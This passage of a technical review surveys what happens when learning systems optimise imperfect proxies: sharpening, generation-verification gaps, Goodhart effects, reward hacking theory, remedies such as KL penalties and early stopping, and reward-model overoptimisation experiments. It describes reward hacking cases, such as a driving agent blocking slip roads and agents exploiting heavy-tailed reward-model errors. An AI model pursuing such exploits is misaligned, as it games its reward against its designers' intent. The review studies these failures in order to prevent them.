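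Sharpening can still raise a model's overall score. For example, a model might answer ten two-choice questions, giving its majority answer to each one 60% of the time. If the majority answer is right for seven of them, the model scores 54% on average. Once training has put all the probability on the majority answers, it scores 70%, but it has learned nothing new and can no longer produce the right answer to the other three questions. This calculation treats the questions separately. In practice, training on one question affects the answers to others, and errors in the labels may partly cancel across a batch, though this can be tested only with training runs.

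Other rewards for confidence have a similar effect. If the reward is the logarithm of the output's own probability under the old policy, the formula raises each old probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. With β = 1, probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 become 0.69 and 0.31. He and colleagues extend their analysis to several rewards of this type and again conclude that training amplifies the model's initial preferences. Under all of these rewards, an output that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

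### Recognising good answers

A majority vote uses only the frequency of each answer. A model can also read an answer and judge it, and its judgement may contain information that the frequencies do not. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model could gain from this. The model generates many answers, gives each a score, and discards or reweights them by score. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in average quality:

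gap = J(reweighted answers) − J(original answers),

where J is the observer's measure. For a single question, with u the true quality of an answer and w the weight that the model's score gives it, the gap equals the covariance of u and w divided by the average weight. It is therefore positive exactly when better answers tend to receive larger weights.

This can help in the case in the second row of the table, where the right answer has a probability of 0.40. Suppose the model, acting as judge, accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 24 percentage points over the original 40%. Training on the accepted answers can improve the model's first attempts by most of that gap. The gain is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the model already had the information,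 but used it only when judging answers and not when producing them.

The gap can close over repeated rounds. If the judge's errors were random, a second round with the same judge would raise the share of right answers from 64% to about 83%. But if the judge always accepts the same wrong answers, the first round has already removed every answer it can reject, and the second changes nothing. Song and colleagues' experiments look more like the second case. On school mathematics problems, with models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for all sizes. Over the rounds, the models became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models lost rare correct answers because they could not recognise them.

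Their other measurements show that the gap depends on what the model has learned as well as on the task. On factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the Qwen-2 models had gaps of less than one percentage point, even though the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that has not learned a fact can't recognise it any better than it can recall it. Checking a completed four-by-four sudoku is much easier than filling one in, but only the largest models had a substantial gap on this task. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own judgement raised this by 17 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter model, which could not carry out the check, gained nothing.

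Two details limit what these experiments show about closed systems. Song and colleagues reported results with the score thresholds that worked best, which could be found only by using the true answers. For two of the models, accuracy also rose more after the first round of training than the filtering could explain, because the models had learned to put their answers in the format that the test required. That raises the accuracy an observer measures, but it isn't an improvement in mathematics.

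*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) gives a computational reason why a model may recognise a good answer more easily than it produces one. A language model writes one token at a time, and the most likely first token may not begin the most likely answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.30. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that answer has a probability of 0.36. A model that always takes the most likely next token will start with A and miss the most probable answer. It can easily compute the probability of any given answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers is computationally intractable in the worst case.

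Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards outputs that it scores highly itself. In the version they analyse mathematically, the score is the log-probability of the whole answer. One of their procedures samples N answers to each prompt, keeps the most probable and trains the model on it. Once training gives the most probable answer a probability above one half, choosing the most likely token at each step is guaranteed to find it, so the model no longer needs to sample many answers.

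The cost of getting there depends on coverage, which Huang and colleagues define more narrowly than Schaul does. Let y*(x) be the model's most probable answer to prompt x. Their coverage coefficient is

C = E[1/π(y*(x) | x)],

averaged over prompts. If the most probable answer to every prompt has a probability of 0.01, C is 100, and the model needs about 300 samples per prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. A few hard prompts can dominate the average. With probabilities of 0.1 on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the rest, C is about 10,000.

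They prove that, for some classes of models, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples of at least the order of

C log|Π| / (ε² (1 + log(C/ε))),

where |Π| is the number of models in the class and ε is the share of prompts on which the method may fail. Their sample-and-train procedure comes close to this minimum when it takes the same number of samples for every prompt. Methods that explore the possible answers deliberately can sometimes do better.

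These theorems guarantee that the model will reach the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, but not that this answer is good. Huang and colleagues found some evidence that more probable answers are better. In one small model's solutions to mathematics problems, the correct ones tended to have higher probabilities than the incorrect ones. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers also often beat taking the most probable token at each step. If the model is confidently wrong on a question, the same guarantee means that training will reliably teach it the wrong answer.

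### When the reward may be wrong

Everitt and colleagues' worst-case result applies when nobody can confirm that the score is correct. The robot then cannot tell a world where the true reward is R from one where it is 1 − R. If the two worlds are equally likely beforehand, the robot's observations contain no information about which one it is in. By the data-processing inequality, nothing it computes from those observations can contain any either, however long it learns or well it reasons.

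To escape the result, Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q states are corrupt. This is not enough if the robot can learn about the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, because all its evidence then comes through a sensor that the shower may have broken. They therefore consider feedback that lets the robot learn about one state while it is in another, for example by reading about showers in a library. If 2q + 1 different states provide evidence about the shower, at least q + 1 of them are not corrupt, so the majority is right. For example, if at most two states are corrupt, evidence from five states is enough.

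This is also a majority vote, but it works because there is a known limit on how many of the sources can be wrong. Repeated answers from one model have no such limit. If the model misunderstands a question, all its answers can be wrong in the same way, and sampling more of them only makes a wrong majority more likely.

Everitt and colleagues also propose optimising less hard. Imagine 1,000 states in which the robot could choose to stay. At least 100 have a true reward of 0.9 or more, and at most 10 are corrupt. If the robot goes to the state with the highest observed reward, it may end up in a corrupt one with a true reward of zero. Suppose it instead picks at random among all the states with an observed reward of at least 0.9. Even if all ten corrupt states falsely show such a reward, the good ones outnumber them by at least ten to one, so the robot can expect a true reward of at least 0.81.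 This protection depends on good states being common. If only one state in the thousand were good, the random choice would usually land on a corrupt one.

With a strong enough assumption, a system can learn all it needs from a few outside answers. In an example from Lu, an unknown rule uses some (possibly none) of the last three binary digits of a whole number, and its answer is yes if an odd number of those digits are 1. There are eight such rules, and a teacher who knows the right one answers questions about particular numbers. For 3, 5 and 6, the teacher answers no, yes and yes. Two rules fit these answers. One uses the last two digits and the other uses only the third from last, and they disagree about the number 1. The question about 6 added no information, because its answer followed from the first two. If the learner had asked about 1 instead, the three answers would have identified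 the rule, and therefore the answer for every whole number. The system could then safely be closed because it would no longer need the teacher.

The guarantee holds only if the rule is one of the eight. Lu proves that no general procedure, working from the code alone, can always supply the information that such a guarantee requires, even when there are only two candidate programs. Somebody has to supply that information, though this may be easy in particular cases, as it is for the three digits.

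### What the results jointly allow and forbid

These results set no fixed limit on how skilled a closed system can become. It can work out the consequences of rules it already has, train its model on what it has not yet learned from stored records, and raise its usual answers to the level of its own best judgement. If the system includes a proof checker, a model that at first finds a proof once in a thousand attempts can learn to find it nearly every time, then use it to attempt harder theorems. Each of these gains depends on something present at the start and may require an enormous amount of computation.

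The same system cannot discover an outside fact if nothing inside it bears on that fact. It may guess correctly, but it cannot tell the correct guess from the others. When the majority answer to a question is wrong, a majority vote on that question cannot correct it. A judge can, but only if the model produces the right answer often enough for the judge to see it and the judge recognises it as right.

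The system also cannot confirm from its scores alone that they still follow the observer's measure. In the table of majority votes, the reward rises in the same way whether the model is becoming right or wrong. To predict which will happen, the system's designers need the right answers to at least a sample of the questions, or other evidence that the model's most frequent answers tend to be correct.

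## Theory: what happens when an imperfect proxy is optimised

Optimising a proxy means searching for the cases with the highest scores, and a proxy that is accurate on typical cases may be badly wrong about the highest-scoring ones. How much the observer loses depends on how large the errors can be and whether they are related to true value.

### Choosing the best of many

Choosing is the simplest kind of optimisation. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 summaries and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let V be a summary's true value by the observer's measure, and let the proxy be U = V + X, where X is an error. V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

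The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The proxy has a standard deviation of √2, so the best proxy score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Since value and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any given score:

E[V | U = u] = u/2.

The winning summary therefore has an average true value of about 2.3, compared with 3.2 if it were chosen by true value and 0 if it were chosen at random.

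The observer is disappointed because the summary's true value is only half its score, but the selection still helped. With a million summaries, the winner would average 6.9 on the proxy and 3.4 in true value. Selecting from more summaries keeps raising the winner's true value, but the gain is always only 71% of what selecting by true value would achieve.

### Errors with heavy tails

This result depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. A total of 8 is about nine million times as likely to come from a value of 4 and an error of 4 as from a value of 0 and an error of 8, so a very high score is good evidence of high value.

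A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. When a proxy's error is heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error on an ordinary candidate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of candidates scoring above a threshold returns to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

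The table compares a standard normal error with one that is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x². The true value is standard normal in both cases.

| Share of candidates kept, by proxy score | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 17% | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 4.6% | 1.48 | 0.47 |
| 1.0% | 1.88 | 0.21 |
| 0.01% | 2.80 | 0.02 |

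With the heavy-tailed error, mild selection works well, but strict selection loses nearly all the gain. The outcome is still no worse than a random choice, because an error unrelated to value doesn't favour bad candidates over good ones.

If error and value are related, even well-behaved errors can cause harm. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, value is standard normal, candidates with values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. The proxy is right on average at every level of value, but nearly all the candidates with very high scores are middling ones with large positive errors. The paper gives the limiting value of the selected candidates as 0. It should be 1, because selection still favours the better of the middling candidates, but either way the gain stops growing.

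If we change the example slightly, so that only candidates with values between −2 and −1 have such errors, stricter selection produces a real decline. Nearly four in five candidates that score above 2 are truly good, but more than 99% of those that score above 5 are bad. As selection gets stricter still, the value of the selected candidates ends up near −1, which is worse than choosing at random.

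### What the proxy leaves out

Error and value are related in this harmful way whenever the agent can raise its score by using up something the observer values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the case in which the proxy omits some of what matters. The state of the world has L attributes, each of which increases the observer's utility as it rises. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all be raised indefinitely, and lowering one makes room to raise another. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes but ignores at least one. The agent eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

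In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, so utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, all four reach 5 and utility rises to 20, the highest possible. But the proxy is then at 10 and can still increase. It reaches its maximum of 14.1 when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the other two are at zero. Utility has then fallen to 14.1, below its starting value of 16.

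They prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the optimiser could still trade some of it for a higher score. The harm depends on how low that minimum is. Suppose a system divides ten hours between two tasks, and utility is the sum of the logarithms of the hours spent on each. An equal division gives a utility of 3.2. If the proxy counts only one task, the system might leave six minutes for the other, which lowers utility to about zero, or 3.6 seconds, which lowers it to −4.6. Utility keeps falling without limit as the time left for the other task approaches zero.

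Their main theorem gives two conditions that together make such unlimited loss certain. The first is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, when each attribute brings diminishing benefit for the resources it takes, under some further technical conditions. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually brings utility below any chosen level, whatever algorithm the agent uses.

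The theorem does not cover an omitted attribute that never competes with the measured ones. It also applies only to the end of optimisation, and in the content example the early stages were beneficial. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem disappears if the agent holds every omitted attribute constant, because gains on a suitable proxy are then gains in utility. But somebody has to give the agent a way to recognise the attributes that the proxy omits. In their other main remedy, a person replaces the proxy as circumstances change, which a closed system does not allow.

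A proxy can also include everything that matters and still fail because it rewards a means as well as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight mistake of this kind can have severe consequences. In its example, reaching the final goal earns a large reward M, but the agent then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is correct except that it also gives a reward of M/20 for each step spent at an intermediate goal. If the wait lasts a hundred steps, pursuing the final goal earns about M/100 per step, while staying at the intermediate goal earns M/20. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore never goes on to the final goal. Without the long wait, the same mistake might do no harm.

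### Unhackable proxies

Some proxies might be safe however hard an agent optimises them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this precise. Let J₁(π) be the expected total that policy π earns under the true reward, and J₂(π) the total it earns under the proxy. The two are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

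J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise they are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. The definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy may miss some differences that matter.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot must choose one of the eight possible sets of rooms, because it never ranks a set above one with a higher true reward.

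The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can also choose at random. Cleaning the attic and kitchen has a true value of 2 and a proxy score of 1. If the robot instead cleans the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing, the expected true value and expected proxy score are both 1.2. The random plan therefore has a higher proxy score than cleaning the attic and kitchen, but a lower true value.

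A policy's occupancy measure records how often the policy takes each action in each state, usually with less weight on later steps. Expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the corresponding rewards, so the expected totals for the proxy and the true reward are both linear functions of the occupancy measure. Unless these two functions rank all policies the same way, or one of them is constant, there is a direction in which the proxy total rises and the true total falls. If the set of policies includes all small variations of some policy, the agent can take a small step from that policy in this direction.

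Skalse and colleagues prove that, on any set of policies that includes all small variations of at least one member, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, since those sets also include all small variations of some of their members. It also applies to a language model that gives every possible token some probability and can adjust those probabilities freely.

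Useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of more than two policies, and for some infinite sets that contain no such neighbourhood. A system that only chooses among a few saved versions of a model could therefore have one, but the proxy it actually uses may still be hackable.

Under this strict definition, a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or no learning process would find the better policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy might not be hacked in practice. Their result rules out an absolute guarantee, so it is more useful to ask how far an agent can safely optimise. The four remedies below all need an assumption about the proxy's errors, and a closed system must be given that assumption at the start.

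### A KL penalty

The most common remedy is the penalty already used in the theory of sharpening, which subtracts β from the agent's objective for each unit of KL divergence from its starting policy. The best policy is again found by multiplying the starting probability of each output by exp(U/β) and rescaling. If value and error are independent standard normals, the average true value under this policy is 1/β and the KL divergence is 1/β², so the average true value is the square root of the divergence. Optimising true value directly would give √2 times as much for the same divergence, so the loss is 29%, the same as in selection.

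Kwa and colleagues prove a more general guarantee. If value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens. But if error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve very high proxy scores with almost no penalty. For example, the heavy-tailed error in the table exceeds a million with a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this probability to one in 100,000 adds about 20 to the average proxy score, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 and no change in average true value. Almost no penalty weak enough to allow useful learning would discourage this policy.

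The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. A reward with fixed upper and lower limits would also prevent this failure. But true rewards are sometimes heavy-tailed themselves. For example, an agent that trades shares would learn to ignore very large gains and losses if its designers capped the reward.

Whether reward models have heavy-tailed errors is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models and found scores that were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. A stronger search might still find a heavier tail.

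The penalty is guaranteed to be safe only if the errors are independent of true value as well as light-tailed. Experimenters have measured declines in true value when optimising reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value are related. The designers of a closed system can see the proxy score and the KL divergence, but they can't tell from either whether the errors are independent. They also have to choose β in advance, making it large enough for the penalty to have much effect but small enough for the agent to learn much.

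### Stopping early

If true value tends to rise and then fall, the agent could stop before the fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the geometry of occupancy measures to explain when to stop. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. An agent that starts inside the solid and increases the proxy as steeply as possible moves in a straight line. This improves both the proxy and the true reward if their directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the agent reaches a face, it cannot continue straight, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true reward.

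A two-dimensional example shows how optimising a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. Let each policy be a point (x, y), with x + 0.2y at most 1 and y at most 3. The true reward is x and the proxy is x + y, so their directions are 45 degrees apart. Starting from (0, 0), the agent increases the proxy by moving diagonally until it reaches the boundary at (0.83, 0.83), which raises the true reward from 0 to 0.83. It then moves along the boundary to (0.4, 3), which raises the proxy from 1.7 to 3.4 but lowers the true reward to 0.4.

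The stopping rule needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The agent stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below

sin(θ) × ‖R‖,

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, here √2. With θ at 45 degrees, the threshold is 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit on the diagonal but only 0.78 along the boundary, so the agent stops at the corner, before the decline. If the designers had wrongly set θ at 30 degrees, the threshold would be 0.71 and the agent would carry on to the bad end.

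Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if the proxy's rate of gain only falls as training goes on, the rule stops at the point on the path with the best worst case over all true rewards within the angle θ of the proxy. Their experiments used small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. True reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of the runs, and the rule prevented every such fall. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within θ might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. In the two-dimensional example, stopping at the corner would have lost half of the achievable reward if the true reward had been x + y.

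The angle is also hard to obtain. The experimenters could compute it because they had generated both reward functions. For a real task, the designers could estimate it from expert judgements before the system closes. If they underestimate it, the agent may do as badly as one with no stopping rule, whereas an overestimate only makes the agent stop too soon. Applying the rule also requires estimating occupancy measures, which takes a lot of computation in large environments.

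### Limits based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the observation that people usually choose a proxy because it tracks the true aim under ordinary behaviour. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the true aim is to reduce total commuting time. Average speed is a reasonable proxy, because in ordinary driving higher speeds mean shorter journeys. An agent that maximised it learned to block the slip roads onto the motorway, so the cars already on the motorway moved faster while those on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

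In one definition of reward hacking, a proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is a positive value r over the states and actions that a chosen base policy produces. Reward hacking then means optimising such a proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy. This is more lenient than Skalse and colleagues' definition, since it allows the proxy and the true reward to rank some pairs of policies in opposite orders, as long as the final policy is no worse than the base.

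Let G be the gain in true reward over the base policy and g the gain in proxy reward, each divided by its standard deviation under the base policy. Their theorem states that

G ≥ (1/r) × [g − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from that of the base policy. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the proxy has gained 0.9 standard deviations and χ² is 1. The square root is 0.6, so the true reward has risen by at least 0.3/0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. If the agent had needed a divergence of 3 for the same proxy gain, the square root would be 1.04 and the bound would be negative, so the true reward might have fallen.

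If the agent maximises the quantity in brackets, it cannot do worse than the base policy. Keeping the base policy makes that quantity zero, so the best available policy has a bound of at least zero. The theorem does not guarantee an improvement, and when the correlation is weak, the agent may have to stay close to the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

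The limit differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. First, the KL penalty for a sequence of decisions compares the actions that the two policies choose in each state, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the policies reach each state and take each action there. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent that gives slightly less insulin each time looks similar to the base policy at every step, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Second, the chi-squared divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when the agent favours outputs that were very rare under the base policy. With a KL penalty, the agent can exploit an enormous error in the proxy on such outputs with only a small penalty. For a chatbot trained on single answers, the two comparisons are equivalent, so only the second difference matters.

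In the diabetes simulation, training without any limit gave a true reward of −599,000, against −72,600 for the base policy. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73,400, and the best chi-squared limit on occupancy gave −47,600. These figures overstate what a closed system could do, because Laidlaw and colleagues reported results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. The theory recommends a strength, but calculating it requires r, so people must first measure the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour. If r is correct, the guarantee still holds after the system closes, because it is always relative to the same base policy.

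*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a stronger result for an open system. Its method uses feedback to correct the proxy, and the best policy for the corrected proxy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The guarantee comes from changing the proxy, and a closed system has no new information to correct it with.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

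The remedies so far accept the proxy as given and restrict how far the agent pursues it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead has the agent reason about why its designer wrote that reward. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps with only these two kinds of ground and never thinks of lava. If the reward function doesn't account for lava, a robot that follows it literally will cross lava whenever that is shorter.

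The proposed robot assumes that its designer chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote for each kind of ground, and w the weights she might truly intend. Let φ̃ record how much of each kind of ground the robot would cross in the test environment if it followed w̃. The probability of the intended weights is then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(k w·φ̃) / Z(w).

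P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the stated reward, k represents the designer's competence, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other stated rewards would have done. The test maps contained no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward she wrote. Her reward is evidence about grass and dirt, but it leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as before.

The robot still has to act under this uncertainty. Suppose the weight on lava is equally likely to be +6 or −6, and crossing one square of lava saves two steps, each with a reward of −1. The average weight is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward will still take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case in a sample of plausible reward functions. It then treats the weight on lava as −6 and goes round it.

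This method uses the designer's knowledge of where she tested the reward, which an ordinary agent ignores, so it adds no information from outside. In the simulations, the robot usually avoided lava, even when it received only raw sensor readings and had no lava detector. It did less well when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. This made the inference harder because the robot had to infer the intended reward from behaviour planned on those labels, which are not a linear function of the sensor readings.

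There is no comparable guarantee that the true reward will not fall. The robot's initial candidates must include a reward close to the true one, because evidence cannot give weight to a possibility the robot has excluded. The calculation is also demanding, because Z(w) requires working out how the robot would behave under many alternative rewards. The experiments used only small grids and simple linear rewards.

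Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises. It would be just as unsure of the value of an unexpected pot of gold, and might go round that too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will eventually need to ask its designer about such cases. In a closed system it cannot ask, so it can only avoid anything the designer did not test.

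## Experiments with a signal fixed in advance

To find out what optimising a proxy does, experimenters freeze the proxy, train an agent against it, and score the agent with a second measure that the agent has no access to. They could work out the result from theory if they knew exactly how the proxy errs, but nobody knows this for a real reward model.

### The gold measure and its faults

In a typical experiment, the experimenters treat the scores of a large reward model, called the gold model, as the truth. The gold model labels pairs of answers, and a smaller reward model learns to predict the labels. The experimenters then freeze the smaller model and let an agent optimise the scores it gives. They periodically score the agent's latest answers with the gold model too, but the agent never receives those scores. The system is therefore closed while the agent learns, and the gold model stands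 in for the observer.

People would be more convincing observers, but fitting a curve takes many judgements at each stage of training, and a model can supply them for less money. A model used as the gold measure has faults of its own, though, and it may share them with the proxy, especially if both were trained from the same pretrained model. For instance, if both score confident wrong answers too highly, an agent that learns to write such answers will raise both scores, and the experiment will record an improvement.

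Gold models can also disagree with one another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared two judge models from different families, either of which could have served as the gold measure. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems. On open-ended prompts it was −0.21, so an answer that one model scored highly tended to get a low score from the other. An experiment on such prompts could easily lead to opposite conclusions depending on which model was the gold measure.

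A fall in the gold score is therefore better evidence than a rise. When the score falls, the proxy no longer tracks the model that produced its labels, regardless of what people would have thought of the answers.

### The overoptimisation curves

The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the agent usually had 1.2 billion.

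They optimised each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the agent writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so its parameters never change. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the agent itself. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The curves that fitted the gold score were

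R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α sets the initial rate of gain and β sets how quickly that rate falls, and each method has its own values. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 answers per prompt. The score would return to its starting level at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million answers per prompt. In general, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the divergence of the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

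Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Their reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's score, the only score available to a closed system.

Larger reward models were more robust. In reinforcement learning, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α hardly changed. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A closed system can only reuse the comparisons it already has.

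An agent with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence. This comparison covers only two sizes of a model from 2020. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might break down for an agent that could deliberately manipulate its reward model.

A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like early stopping. The researchers suspected that this result depended heavily on the training settings, so it is weak evidence against penalties in general. But it does suggest that using a penalty doesn't remove the need to know where the gold score peaks.

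Light-tailed errors unrelated to quality cannot explain the decline, because with such errors the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to score longer answers higher will keep doing so after extra length stops helping. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments did not test it separately.

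### Later tests of the curves

The same rise and fall appears when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the agent directly on recorded comparisons, and used the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred as the gold measure. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in the square root of the divergence did about as well. *RePO* (2025) found that the formula also fitted a method that never computes the divergence, once a different measure of distance was substituted. Because so many variants fit, the results are much stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for any particular equation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as consistent across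 training methods and model sizes.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and came from a different model family. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had each proxy choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak score grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

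Their theory explains why the growth is so slow. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the most an agent can learn from them is which of those answers is best, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws increases. If the true values of answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the average gain of any policy is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

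where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p equal to 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2. By the same formula, there is no point in allowing more than about 7 nats of divergence with 600 comparisons, or more than about 13 with 300,000.

This is the nearest thing in the literature to a rule that the designers of a closed system could apply in advance, but it has gaps. The theorem limits the gain but does not predict a decline beyond the limit. For the smallest proxy, growth in line with log M itself fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992. Every increase in the number of comparisons also increased the number of prompts, which ranged from two to 1,000, so the benefit may have come from the variety of prompts as much as from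 the number of comparisons. The experiments used only selection and reweighting of a fixed set of answers, without training an agent.

With some newer reward models, the gold score seems to peak later. *APLOT* (2025), which introduces a different way to train reward models, reports that gold scores from a 27-billion-parameter model kept rising as the number of answers went from 1 to 405. But 405 answers correspond to only 5 nats, so a decline could still begin later. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models over the same range. The standard one gave its chosen answers the highest scores of the three, but the gold model gave those answers the lowest, so choosing a reward model by proxy scores alone would have selected the worst one.

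### Several judges instead of one

Averaging several reward models should help if they make different mistakes. Suppose J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, this variance is 0.6σ², and even an unlimited number of judges would only reduce it to 0.5σ². Afrin and Shihab prove that when an agent picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the winner's average error is at most √(2v log K), where v is this variance, if the errors' tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. For 32 answers and σ = 1, the bound is 2.6 with one judge, 2.0 with five and 1.9 with infinitely many.

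A closed system also cannot detect errors that its judges share. If all five judges score a long summary two points too high, their scores are the same as if the summary were two points better and scored correctly. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors that averaging already reduces, so a system that treats agreement as a sign of safety may be most confident when all its judges make the same error.

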